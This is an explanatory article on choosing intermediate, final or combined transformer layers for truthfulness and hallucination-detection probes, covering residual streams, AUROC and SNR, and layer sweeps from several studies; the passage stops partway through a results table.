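# Which transformer layer to read for truthfulness: intermediate layers, the final layer, or all of them together

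## What it means to read a layer for truthfulness

A large language model can write a fluent sentence that is factually wrong. While it processes a sentence, the model computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and a small classifier trained on those numbers, called a probe, can often tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes an early and widely copied probe. Probing leaves the model unchanged but requires access to its internals, so the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. These models compute in a stack of layers, often around 32. A probe usually takes its input from just one layer, and researchers disagree about which one it should be.

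Many of the papers call factual errors "hallucinations" and their subject "hallucination detection". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as coherent text that is factually inaccurate. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025), a master's thesis, uses the word for plausible output without factual support. The two meanings differ when a model summarises an article. As Azaria and Mitchell point out, a summary that adds a detail missing from the article counts as a hallucination even if the detail is true.

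### How a transformer builds its residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In Llama-2-7B, a model that recurs throughout this literature, the vector has 4,096 numbers. It then passes through 32 layers, and each layer changes it by addition only. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two additions that make up layer *l* in roughly this form:

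h_mid = h_(l−1) + attention output of layer *l*

h_l = h_mid + feed-forward output of layer *l*

The attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions by transforming their vectors and adding a weighted sum of the results to the current vector. The feed-forward block uses only the current position's vector. It multiplies this vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

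The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. A hidden state is the value of that vector at one token position after one layer. A 32-layer model therefore produces 320 hidden states for a ten-token sentence, and a typical probe uses one of them.

The model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state. It multiplies this state by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. An intermediate hidden state affects the prediction only through later layers.

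Because every step is an addition, the last hidden state equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added at that position. The last state can still be less informative to a simple probe than an earlier one, because a later layer can add something that cancels or swamps an earlier contribution, and the parts can't be recovered from the sum alone.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text. Most studies read that hidden state, though the choice of token position affects the results.

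### Probes and layer sweeps

The simplest probe is linear. It takes a hidden state *h* and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the label 1 stands for "false", *p* is the probe's estimate of the chance that the text is false. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far along it a hidden state lies.

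Training adjusts *w* and *b* on labelled examples until *p* is high for false texts and low for true ones. With 4,096 weights and often only a few thousand examples, a probe can easily memorise its training data. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit this, and they always need to test on examples that the probe has not seen. In five-fold cross-validation, a common method, they split the data into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Azaria and Mitchell made the test harder by training on five topics and testing on a sixth, so that the probe could not succeed by learning what false sentences about cities, for example, look like.

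Some probes are small neural networks, such as Azaria and Mitchell's, which had three hidden layers. Some studies read the outputs of the attention or feed-forward blocks instead of the residual stream. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tried both kinds of block and reported consistent trends. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) read attention outputs by default in *HalluTracer*. When they switched to the residual stream, results hardly changed on two datasets and improved on a third by about two percentage points in five models.

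A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information that correlates with truth but, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, not that the model uses this information when generating text.

In a layer sweep, the researcher trains a separate probe at every layer and compares their scores. One pass of the text through the model yields the hidden states of all layers, so a sweep takes little compute. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) scored all layers on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) extended the sweep to several token positions at every layer.

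Many papers then report the best-scoring layer. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), which probed neuron activations in four models, lists layers 17, 14, 10 and 15 as the best. If the same test data are used both to choose the layer and to score it, the score will be somewhat too high, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Papers call a layer chosen this way the "oracle" layer. Lee and colleagues also tested a method that avoids this problem by choosing its layers through cross-validation within the training data.

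### Measuring how well a probe separates true from false

A probe's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off between "true" and "false". Azaria and Mitchell tested one of their probes on 245 sentences written by the model OPT-6.7b. According to the figures that Servedio and colleagues reprint, the same probe scores gave 62% accuracy at the default cut-off and 71% at a tuned one.

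For this reason most later papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly drawn false item as more suspect than a randomly drawn true one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers multiply by 100, so a "point" of AUROC is 0.01.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes the same separation in another way. It is the gap between the average scores of false and true items, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

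SNR = (mean of false − mean of true) / √((variance of false + variance of true) / 2)

The two measures are linked if the scores are bell-shaped. Draw one false and one true item and subtract the true item's score from the false one's. The average difference is the gap between the two means. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, which is twice the pooled variance. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, hence

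AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. An SNR of 2 gives Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. An SNR of 1 gives 0.76, and an SNR of 3 gives 0.98. The curve flattens, so the same improvement in SNR adds 16 points at the lower end and only 6 at the upper. A gain of one AUROC point therefore means more for a detector that is already good than for a mediocre one.

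Real scores are only roughly bell-shaped. Guo and colleagues checked the formula against their measurements and found it off by 0.2 to 1.6 points, with the largest errors where AUROC was above 0.95. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "SNR" differently, to mean how consistently different training examples push a probe's weights in the same direction.

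### Four tasks that share a name

Papers on "truthfulness" or "hallucination" probes set their probes at least four different tasks.

In the oldest task in this literature, the researcher feeds the model a sentence such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and the probe classifies it as true or false. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts how later work replaced Azaria and Mitchell's small network with linear probes, which led researchers to speak of a "truth direction" along which true and false statements separate.

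Another task is telling paired true and false texts apart. For example, a question might appear once with a correct answer ("1") and once with a wrong one ("34"). The model again writes nothing. Lee and colleagues chose this design so that quirks in a model's own writing would not affect the measurement. The task overlaps with statement judging, and they also count Azaria and Mitchell's method as part of the paired setting.

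The task changes more when the probe must judge the model's own finished answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It replied that Derrickson is American and Wood is Canadian, but both are American. A probe for this task reads a hidden state from the reply and should flag the reply as wrong. Someone first has to label the replies. Wang and colleagues matched them against a reference answer and had another language model judge the rest, so any mistakes the judge made ended up in the labels. Researchers must also choose where in the reply to read. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a separate step to locate the few tokens that hold the answer itself.

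Finally, a probe can predict before generation whether the answer will be right. For the Derrickson question, it would read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has produced its first word. The probe is then predicting an error rather than detecting a false statement, and the correct label for a question can differ between models. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe's score also correlated strongly with the model answering "I don't know", so the researchers concluded that it captures confidence as well.

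Probes tested on the same dataset may be performing different tasks, which matters a great deal when comparing papers. Guo and colleagues describe their whole method as prediction before generation, but three of their four benchmarks place a ready-made statement in the prompt, so they test statement judging. With the same method and the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, they report an AUROC of 0.97 for judging True-False statements and 0.71 for predicting the model's own errors on TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues report 0.94 with the same model on TruthfulQA, but they use paired texts.

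Four datasets recur:

- True-False is Azaria and Mitchell's collection of 6,084 sentences on six topics, from cities to chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a value from another row of a table, and Servedio and colleagues object that some came out absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion").
- TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt a model to repeat common human misconceptions. Some studies use its ready-made answers and others have the model write its own.
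- TriviaQA supplies trivia questions with reference answers, and serves mostly for judging or predicting the model's own answers.
- HaluEval covers several kinds of text. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 examples from its dialogue part, whereas Wang and colleagues used it to test whether models summarise correctly.

### Layer numbers and relative depth

Papers number layers differently. Wang and colleagues count from 1 to L, the total number of layers. Guo and colleagues count from 0 to L − 1, so their layer 16 is the seventeenth. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) counts from 0 to L. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), layer 0 is the embedding layer, meaning the starting vectors before any transformer layer has acted. An off-by-one difference rarely matters in itself, but it can make two papers seem to disagree when they don't.

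Differences in model size are a bigger obstacle to comparing layer numbers. Layer 16 is halfway up a 32-layer model but only a fifth of the way up Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Relative depth, the layer's number divided by the number of layers, corrects for this. *PARALLAX* (2026) chose its layers as fractions of depth before seeing any results, and its 0.60 mark is layer 48 of Llama-3.3-70B. Converting to relative depth also changes how far apart results look. Lee and colleagues found that the best single layer was 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. The layer numbers differ by only four, but the relative depths are 0.44 and 0.64.

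Relative depth corrects only for model size, not for differences between tests. *Detection Without Correction* put the best layer of Qwen2.5-7B at a relative depth of 0.85, but it used a different test from Lee and colleagues.

### The four positions

Some researchers hold that a probe should read an intermediate layer, where the signal is strongest, because the last layers are mainly used to select the next token. Others read the final layer, which follows all of the model's processing and is the default in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024). Wang and colleagues argue that the best layer varies so much between models and datasets that a rule has to select it each time. Guo and colleagues train a probe on every layer and average the scores, because they think the evidence is spread across all the layers.

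## The case for an intermediate layer

Researchers who favour an intermediate layer think a model processes a sentence in stages. The early layers identify the words and how they fit together. Later layers add stored facts, such as which country a city belongs to, and the last few turn the result into a prediction of the next token. On this view, a probe should read the residual stream after the facts have been added but before the last few layers. In the studies below, that usually means a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8.

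Azaria and Mitchell made an early case for intermediate layers in 2023. They expected a model to represent whether a sentence is true because truth affects which text is likely to follow. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, the text is likely to call the claim an old misconception, while after the correct version it is more likely to move on to other planets. The final layer should therefore contain this information too, but they suspected that next-token prediction would dominate there, and that layers near the input would hold mostly lower-level information. They didn't know which layer in between would work best, so they tested several.

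### Five layers in two models

Azaria and Mitchell used two 32-layer models, Llama-2-7B and Facebook's older OPT-6.7b. They fed in the sentences of the True-False dataset one at a time and recorded the hidden states after layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. Their paper doesn't specify the token position, but Servedio and colleagues obtained the code and found that it uses the hidden state of the last token. At each layer, Azaria and Mitchell trained their network for five epochs without tuning its settings and averaged three runs. Servedio and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer.

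The table gives the average accuracy over the six topics, each unseen in training, in per cent. Guessing would give 50.

| Layer | Relative depth | Llama-2-7B, Azaria and Mitchell | Llama-2-7B, Servedio and colleagues | OPT-6.7b, Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b, Servedio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.50 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 80.6 | 80.1 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
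| 28 | 0.88 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 65.1 | 66.2 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 64.5 | 64.4 |

In Llama-2-7B, the middle layer beat the final layer by 12 points in the original experiment and by almost 10 in the repeat. In OPT-6.7b, layer 20 beat the final layer by between 6 and 7 points both times. These gaps are too large to be explained by choosing the best of five noisy scores, and in the original runs each of these layers beat the final layer on all six topics.

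The lead varied a lot by topic, though. For Llama-2-7B it was 19 points on companies and only one on chemical elements, where no layer reached 70%. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the models had seen much more training text about cities and companies than about chemical elements. If so, the elements result isn't much of a test, since no layer can reveal a fact the model never learned.

Layer 16 was the lowest layer that Azaria and Mitchell tested, and in Llama-2-7B it was also the best. Accuracy clearly falls from half depth onwards, but it could peak before layer 16. Later researchers adopted the method with the same limitation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last, and reported the best one for each model and type of probe, so it would also have missed an early peak.

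### Do the false sentences explain the result?

Intermediate layers might simply be good for detecting the absurdity of some false sentences in the True-False dataset. Servedio and colleagues built a harder version of the dataset, with more plausible false sentences. They put every available wrong value into each sentence template and used the model under test to compute the perplexity of the result, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. They kept only wrong values whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true sentence, and favoured those with the lowest perplexity. They also dropped facts that the model didn't seem to have learned. This left about 1,600 sentences per model.

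Accuracy fell overall, but the intermediate layers still did better than the final layer. When Servedio and colleagues trained and tested Llama-2-7B probes on the new sentences, accuracy was 77% at layer 16 and 63% at the final layer. Probes trained on the original dataset and tested on the new one reached 74% and 63% at the same layers. Layer 20 of OPT-6.7b was about 7 points more accurate than the final layer with either training set. Absurd sentences made the task easier, but they don't explain the difference between layers.

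*Truth is Universal* reads Llama-3-8B at layer 12, a relative depth of 0.38 and a lower layer than Azaria and Mitchell had tested. The researchers chose it by computing a ratio of variances at each layer, not by comparing probes. The ratio divides the variance between the averages of true and false statements by the variance within each group. They averaged over all dimensions of the hidden state, and the ratio was highest at layer 12 across several datasets.

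This ratio is closely related to the SNR. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the two group averages lie half a gap to either side of the overall average, so the variance between groups is gap²/4. Dividing by the variance within groups gives

between-group variance / within-group variance = SNR² / 4

for any single dimension. A probe does something more powerful, since it can combine thousands of dimensions that are individually weak. The layer with the highest ratio is therefore not necessarily the layer where a trained probe would do best.

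A linear probe trained at layer 12 on affirmative and negated statements reached about 95% accuracy on topics it had not seen, so that layer contains plenty of information about truthfulness. But this accuracy doesn't show that layer 12 is better than the others, because the researchers measured it only there and compared layers by the variance ratio instead.

*Truth is Universal* also draws on two earlier papers that found linear truth directions in language models. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues used logistic regression to look for these directions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark ran patching experiments, which copy hidden states from one run of the model into another to see how the output changes. According to *Truth is Universal*, these experiments located the information about a statement's truth at its final token. *Truth is Universal* gives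 this finding about token position as its reason for reading the last token.

### Text that the model wrote itself

The results so far come from ready-made statements, but Azaria and Mitchell also trained probes on the whole True-False dataset and tested them on the 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. The layers ranked differently on these sentences, with an AUROC of 0.66 at layer 16, 0.72 at layer 20, 0.74 at layer 24, and 0.76 at both layer 28 and the final layer. Azaria and Mitchell called this change "somewhat perplexing" and offered no explanation. Servedio and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test on the same sentences.

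With only 245 sentences, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.03. The scores for layer 28 and the final layer are therefore too close to distinguish, but the ten-point gap between the layer at half depth and the final layer is probably not due to chance. Of all the results in the paper that first argued for intermediate layers, this one counts most against them. The probes were trained on short template sentences and tested on much freer ones, which may partly explain the result.

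Servedio and colleagues removed that mismatch by training and testing probes on the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. They had each model answer every question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. Llama-2-7B probes then averaged 59% accuracy at layer 16 and 56% at the final layer. OPT-6.7b probes averaged 58% at layers 20 and 24 and 57% at the final layer. The intermediate layers were again slightly ahead, but none of these probes was accurate enough to be much use in practice.

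The question selection probably made the task unusually hard. A probe can often do well by detecting which questions are difficult for the model, regardless of the answer given. Here nearly every question had both correct and incorrect answers, so this shortcut mostly didn't work.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept all the questions and got much higher scores. They had three models answer questions from four datasets, used GPT-4o to mark the answers, and trained a detector to predict from a single layer whether each answer was correct. In the main experiments, the detector is a small transformer that takes in the hidden states of many token positions, which makes it considerably more flexible than a linear probe.

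The full layer sweeps used WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose with depth, peaked at 0.877 near layer 20 of 28 (relative depth 0.71) and then gradually declined. The peak was near layer 14 of 32 (0.44) in Llama-2-7B and near layer 28 of 35 (0.80) in Gemma-3-4B, whose scores fluctuated noticeably from one layer to the next.

The Qwen2.5-7B sweep probably measured how well detectors judge finished answers. Its peak of 0.877 matches Bhatnagar and colleagues' main result for detectors that read both the question and the answer (0.8767), while detectors that read only the question reached 0.840. The task is not entirely clear, however, because by default Bhatnagar and colleagues read only the question, before the model has answered.

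The Llama-2-7B peak at layer 14 fits well with the earlier work. It is just below the lowest layer that Azaria and Mitchell tried, which was where their accuracy was highest, although their probes judged ready-made statements. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less consistent. The new figure is 0.71, compared with 0.64 from Lee and colleagues and 0.85 from *Detection Without Correction*, which together show only that the best layer is somewhere in the upper half and before the end. Wang and colleagues reject any fixed depth because of this kind of variation.

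*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) examined claims from longer texts. Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B wrote biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. The study split these texts into single claims and used an automatic checker to decide whether a reference text supported each one. It then fed every claim back into the model with the original prompt and trained linear probes on the last token. The probes' F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that are accepted, peaked in the early-middle layers. The study chose layer 15, a relative depth of 0.47 in the 32-layer Mistral and Llama models.

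They then used the layer-15 probes to select training data. When they fine-tuned Mistral on its own biographies, keeping only claims that the probe accepted, the reference texts supported 77% of the claims in its new biographies. Filtering with the automatic checker itself gave 70%. Layer 15 evidently holds a useful signal, though the researchers did not repeat the fine-tuning with probes from other layers.

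### Why the last layers might be harder to read

The usual explanation is that most of what the late layers need to add has little to do with whether a sentence is true. The unembedding step scores each token by how well its vector matches the final hidden state, so by the last layer the state has to point towards the vectors of plausible next tokens. After "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", these might be a full stop, a comma or "and", and they would be much the same if the sentence named the wrong country.

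Layers can turn or stretch the state only by adding a vector to it. Suppose the state has length 10 and the late layers add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum has length 14.1 and points 45 degrees away from the original. The earlier content remains in full, but it makes up a smaller share of the sum. Llama and many other models also rescale the final state to a standard length before comparing it with the vocabulary, which shrinks anything the late layers have not reinforced.

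The late layers make a probe less accurate only when what they add to the hidden state differs from text to text in ways unrelated to truth. If they rotated every hidden state in the same way, a probe trained at the final layer would learn correspondingly rotated weights and do just as well. If they doubled every state, it would learn weights half as large.

A probe might measure hidden states along a single direction. If the average scores of true and false texts at an intermediate layer are 2 apart, and the standard deviation within each group is 1, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 2 and the AUROC is about 0.92.

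The late layers then prepare the next token, which adds noise along the same direction. This noise has a variance of 3 across texts and is independent of everything already there. Independent variances add, so the variance within each group rises from 1 to 4 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2. The average scores are still 2 apart, so the SNR falls to 1 and the AUROC to about 0.76.

The probe's AUROC has dropped 16 points even though the late layers left the original gap between true and false intact. Halving the gap without adding noise would also give an SNR of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76, so a layer sweep can't distinguish the two cases.

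Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that the last few layers discard confidence signals because predicting the next token doesn't require them. They also expected the gap between internal signals and output to widen in larger models, and tested detectors on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As model size increased, AUROC stayed about level on WebQuestions and rose on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The rise doesn't show that the final layer fell further behind the intermediate layers, because the researchers didn't compare the two at each size.

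### Correct selections that don't reach the output

In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) read answers to multiple-choice questions from individual attention "heads", many of which work in parallel in each attention block. A head sets how much it takes from an earlier token by multiplying a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from the earlier one. The researchers computed this product between the last token of the prompt and the line break after each answer option, without the model's adjustment for word position. They counted the option with the highest product as the head's answer. They used 5% of the questions to choose a head and tested it on the rest.

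In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads that did well most consistently were in layers 12 to 21 of 32. The selected head was often more accurate than the model's own output. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, the head was right on 64% of questions and the output on 39%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the figures were 62.5% and 59%. Some larger models were exceptions, such as Llama-3-70B, whose own output was slightly better than its best head on both tests.

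Tulchinskii and colleagues infer that later layers tend to override a correct selection made earlier. This would support reading an intermediate layer, but they compared a chosen attention head with the model's output and did not measure whether a probe could still recover the right option from the final hidden state. Recovering it can be easy even when the model ranks that option's token second.

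Some of the gap also seems to come from the answer format. The researchers had added two options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. On one test about dialogues, the output of Llama-3.1-70B was right only 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four real options, perhaps because it often chose one of the two extra ones. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt recovered part of the missing accuracy, which also suggests that the model had difficulty with the format.

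The output does depend on these heads. When the researchers switched off the selecting heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy fell almost to chance. As a control, they switched off the same number of random heads. Later layers therefore pass on much of what the selecting heads select, even if they sometimes spoil it.

### Lost information or harder reading?

The main objection to the intermediate position is that the worked example placed the noise along the direction the probe was reading. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so the late layers could add their next-token content in other directions. If that content lies at right angles to the truth direction and varies independently, a well-trained probe gives it no weight, and the probe's AUROC stays at 0.92 however large the additions are.

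Even noise along the truth direction can be harmless if the probe can also read that noise somewhere else. Suppose the same noise, with variance 3, also appears along a second direction that contains no information about truth. The probe can subtract the second reading from the first, which cancels the noise and returns the SNR to 2.

The copy need not be perfect. Let the second reading have an additional independent variance of 1. The best a linear probe can then do is subtract three quarters of it, which leaves

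(1/4)² × 3 + (3/4)² × 1 = 0.75

of the added variance instead of 3. With the original variance of 1, the total is 1.75. The SNR is 2/√1.75, or 1.51, and the AUROC is 0.86. The probe has recovered more than half of the 16 points it had lost.

With unlimited training data, a linear probe would do worse at a late layer only if that layer had weakened the signal or added noise that no combination of other dimensions could cancel. In practice, a probe often has only a few thousand examples from which to learn how thousands of dimensions vary together, which it must do to cancel noise. Bhatnagar and colleagues had about 5,800 labelled answers for their Qwen2.5-7B sweep, and their transformer detectors have at least 4 million parameters. Azaria and Mitchell trained every probe for five epochs without any tuning. If late layers contain larger and more varied unrelated variation, probes trained like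 this will score lower there even if all of the information about truthfulness is still present.

This objection applies more strongly to the measure in *Truth is Universal* than it would to a probe. The measure averages over all dimensions, including those unrelated to truth, so any layer that adds varied content to those dimensions lowers the ratio, although a trained probe could ignore that content. The peak at layer 12 mainly shows where truth accounts for the largest share of the variation between statements.

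Azaria and Mitchell always tested their probes on a new topic, which also complicates comparing layers by their scores. At layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, the probes averaged 86% accuracy on the training topics and 71% on the unseen one. Some of that drop is ordinary overfitting, but some may come from cues that work only within a topic. A late layer could contain just as much information about each topic and still score lower if it represents truth less consistently across topics.

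Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving late-layer probes more labelled examples and tuning the penalty on large weights separately for each layer. If the late-layer probes then matched the intermediate-layer ones, that would show the late layers still contain the information. If they levelled off at a lower score, a loss of information would become more likely, though a non-linear probe might still find something the linear one had missed. The distinction matters less to someone who has only two thousand labelled examples and wants a working detector, because a layer that is easier to read is still the better choice with that amount of data.

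## The case for the final layer

The final hidden state comes after all of the model's processing and directly determines the next token. It is also in the same place in every model, so researchers don't have to search for which layer to read. They can argue that using it loses little accuracy, and later studies have measured the loss.

### What the late layers can add

Late layers can add information that was missing at intermediate layers, whereas the case for an intermediate layer depends on what they may do to a signal that is already there. Suppose a model reads "Australia's capital, as every visitor learns, is Sydney" and retrieves the name Canberra while processing the word "capital". The last token's hidden state doesn't contain that name until an attention block copies it there. If this happens in a late layer, a probe reading the last token at an intermediate layer will miss it,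 however well the probe is trained.

Feed-forward blocks can also add information stored in the model's weights. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation of these blocks as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the hidden state and each detected pattern activates a vector stored in the second matrix. A linear probe can't access those matrices, so it can use a stored fact only after some layer has added it to the residual stream.

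Another reason to read the final layer is that a researcher can compute from its hidden state exactly how the model divides its probability between "Sydney" and "Canberra". After an intermediate layer, the remaining layers can still change that split.

The final layer's link to the output is most useful when a probe has to predict an error before the model has written anything. At the end of a question, the next token is the first token of the answer, so the final hidden state determines the probability of each possible first token. Even then the link has limits, since a model can give a wrong answer a probability close to 1. The link is less useful at the end of a finished statement, such as the one about Oranjestad, because the next token has little to do with whether the statement is true.

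### Contrast-consistent search

One early method read the last layer mainly for convenience. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It takes a hidden state from each and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states or all the "No" states, so that the probe can't simply detect the answer word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

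[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from satisfying this by answering 0.5 every time. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, for example, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. With 0.5 for both, they are 0 and 0.25.

Burns and colleagues took the last token's hidden state from the last layer "for simplicity". Three of their six models, T5, UnifiedQA and T0, have both an encoder, which reads the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. For these, they tried the last layer of each part and kept the one that generally gave the lower training loss. They used the decoder for T0 and the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA, so in the latter two models the probe read a state that no decoder layer had yet processed.

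In one of their best-known results, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own calibrated answers from 80% to 71%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search stayed about the same, at 82% before and 84% after. That is good evidence that a probe can stay accurate when the output does not. But the probe read the encoder, so the result doesn't show that the state from which the output is directly computed is equally resistant.

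Across five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 67% for the models' calibrated answers. The average excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on most of the test datasets. Logistic regression with labels reached 84% on the same last-layer hidden states. In GPT-J, the only one of the six models built like today's language models, contrast-consistent search scored 62%, calibrated answers 56% and logistic regression 78%. The last layer evidently held much more information than contrast-consistent search extracted without labels.

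Burns and colleagues also report that their method sometimes worked best on the middle layers. They took this as a sign that the method can use features other than those that produce the model's output. They wanted to find knowledge that the output may misrepresent, so this result gives some reason to read a layer earlier than the last.

### Reading the end of the question

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, compared layers at different depths and found that late layers predicted hallucination better than earlier ones. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts from more than 700 datasets, covering 15 kinds of task such as question answering, translation and summarisation. They trained a small neural network to predict, from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, whether the response would be good or hallucinated.

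The responses were labeled using three automatic measures. One tests whether the response follows from the reference text, another counts shared word sequences, and the third checks the response using questions and answers. A response received a label only if all three measures agreed. This excluded borderline cases, which probably made the task easier. Average accuracy over the 15 tasks was 84%.

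Early layers predicted poorly, intermediate layers did better and deep layers did best. Ji and colleagues point out that this differs from Azaria and Mitchell's result for ready-made statements. The difference is expected given the link to the output, because Ji and colleagues read the position where the answer is about to begin. But their finding favours late layers as a group, not specifically the last one. They say the network's input comes from "a specified layer", so the 84% may not be a final-layer result.

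They explicitly chose the final layer for a preliminary analysis that picked out the eight dimensions of the hidden state sharing the most information with the label. They justified this by citing earlier work showing that the last token's state in the last layer is among the most useful. Azaria and Mitchell's paper is an odd one to cite for this, since the final layer did worst of its five layers on ready-made statements.

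Another experiment by Ji and colleagues weakens the argument from the output. They fed the prompts to Mistral-7B and used its hidden states to predict the errors of Llama-2-7B. Mistral's states have no influence on Llama's output, yet accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.0% for question answering and from 76.9% to 73.1% for translation. The drops for summarisation and dialogue were similarly small. The network must therefore rely mostly on information about the prompt that is present in both models' states, perhaps how difficult the prompt is. Only the remaining few points can come from information about the answer a model is going to give.

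Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, chose a training target that is closer to the output. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The researcher groups answers that mean the same and computes

−Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers that all agree give 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.61 and an even split gives 0.69. Sampling so many answers is expensive, so Kossen and colleagues divide the scores into high and low and train a logistic regression to predict the class from a single hidden state. In one version, the probe reads this state before the model begins to answer.

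A late layer is a natural place to look for semantic entropy because, when answers are one token long, the final hidden state at the end of the question determines how they will vary. However, Kossen and colleagues define their semantic entropy probe (SEP) for any layer and any token position. Lee and colleagues later used "SEP" for a probe on the last layer, which makes the method look more closely tied to that layer than it is by definition.

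### One probe at three depths

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, trained Azaria and Mitchell's network at the middle layer, an upper-middle layer and the final layer. They used these probes to judge four instruction-tuned models' own answers. They trained the probes on a mixture of question-answering datasets and tested them on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and a version of MMLU without answer options.

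The table gives AUROC times 100, averaged over the subjects in each test. Guessing would score 50. The last column is for the method Khanmohammadi and colleagues propose, which also uses the final layer.

| Test | Model | Middle | Upper-middle | Final | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 77.1 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 81.6 |
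| MMLU | Mistral-Small-24B | 49.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 82.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 67.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-14B | 50.1 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Mistral-Small-24B | 49.9 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 77.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 77.8 |
| MMLU, no options | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.8 | 69.3 |
| MMLU, no options | Qwen2.5-14B | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
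| MMLU, no options | Mistral-Small-24B | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 71.4 |
| MMLU, no options | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.9 | 49.8 | 49.8 | 66.4 |

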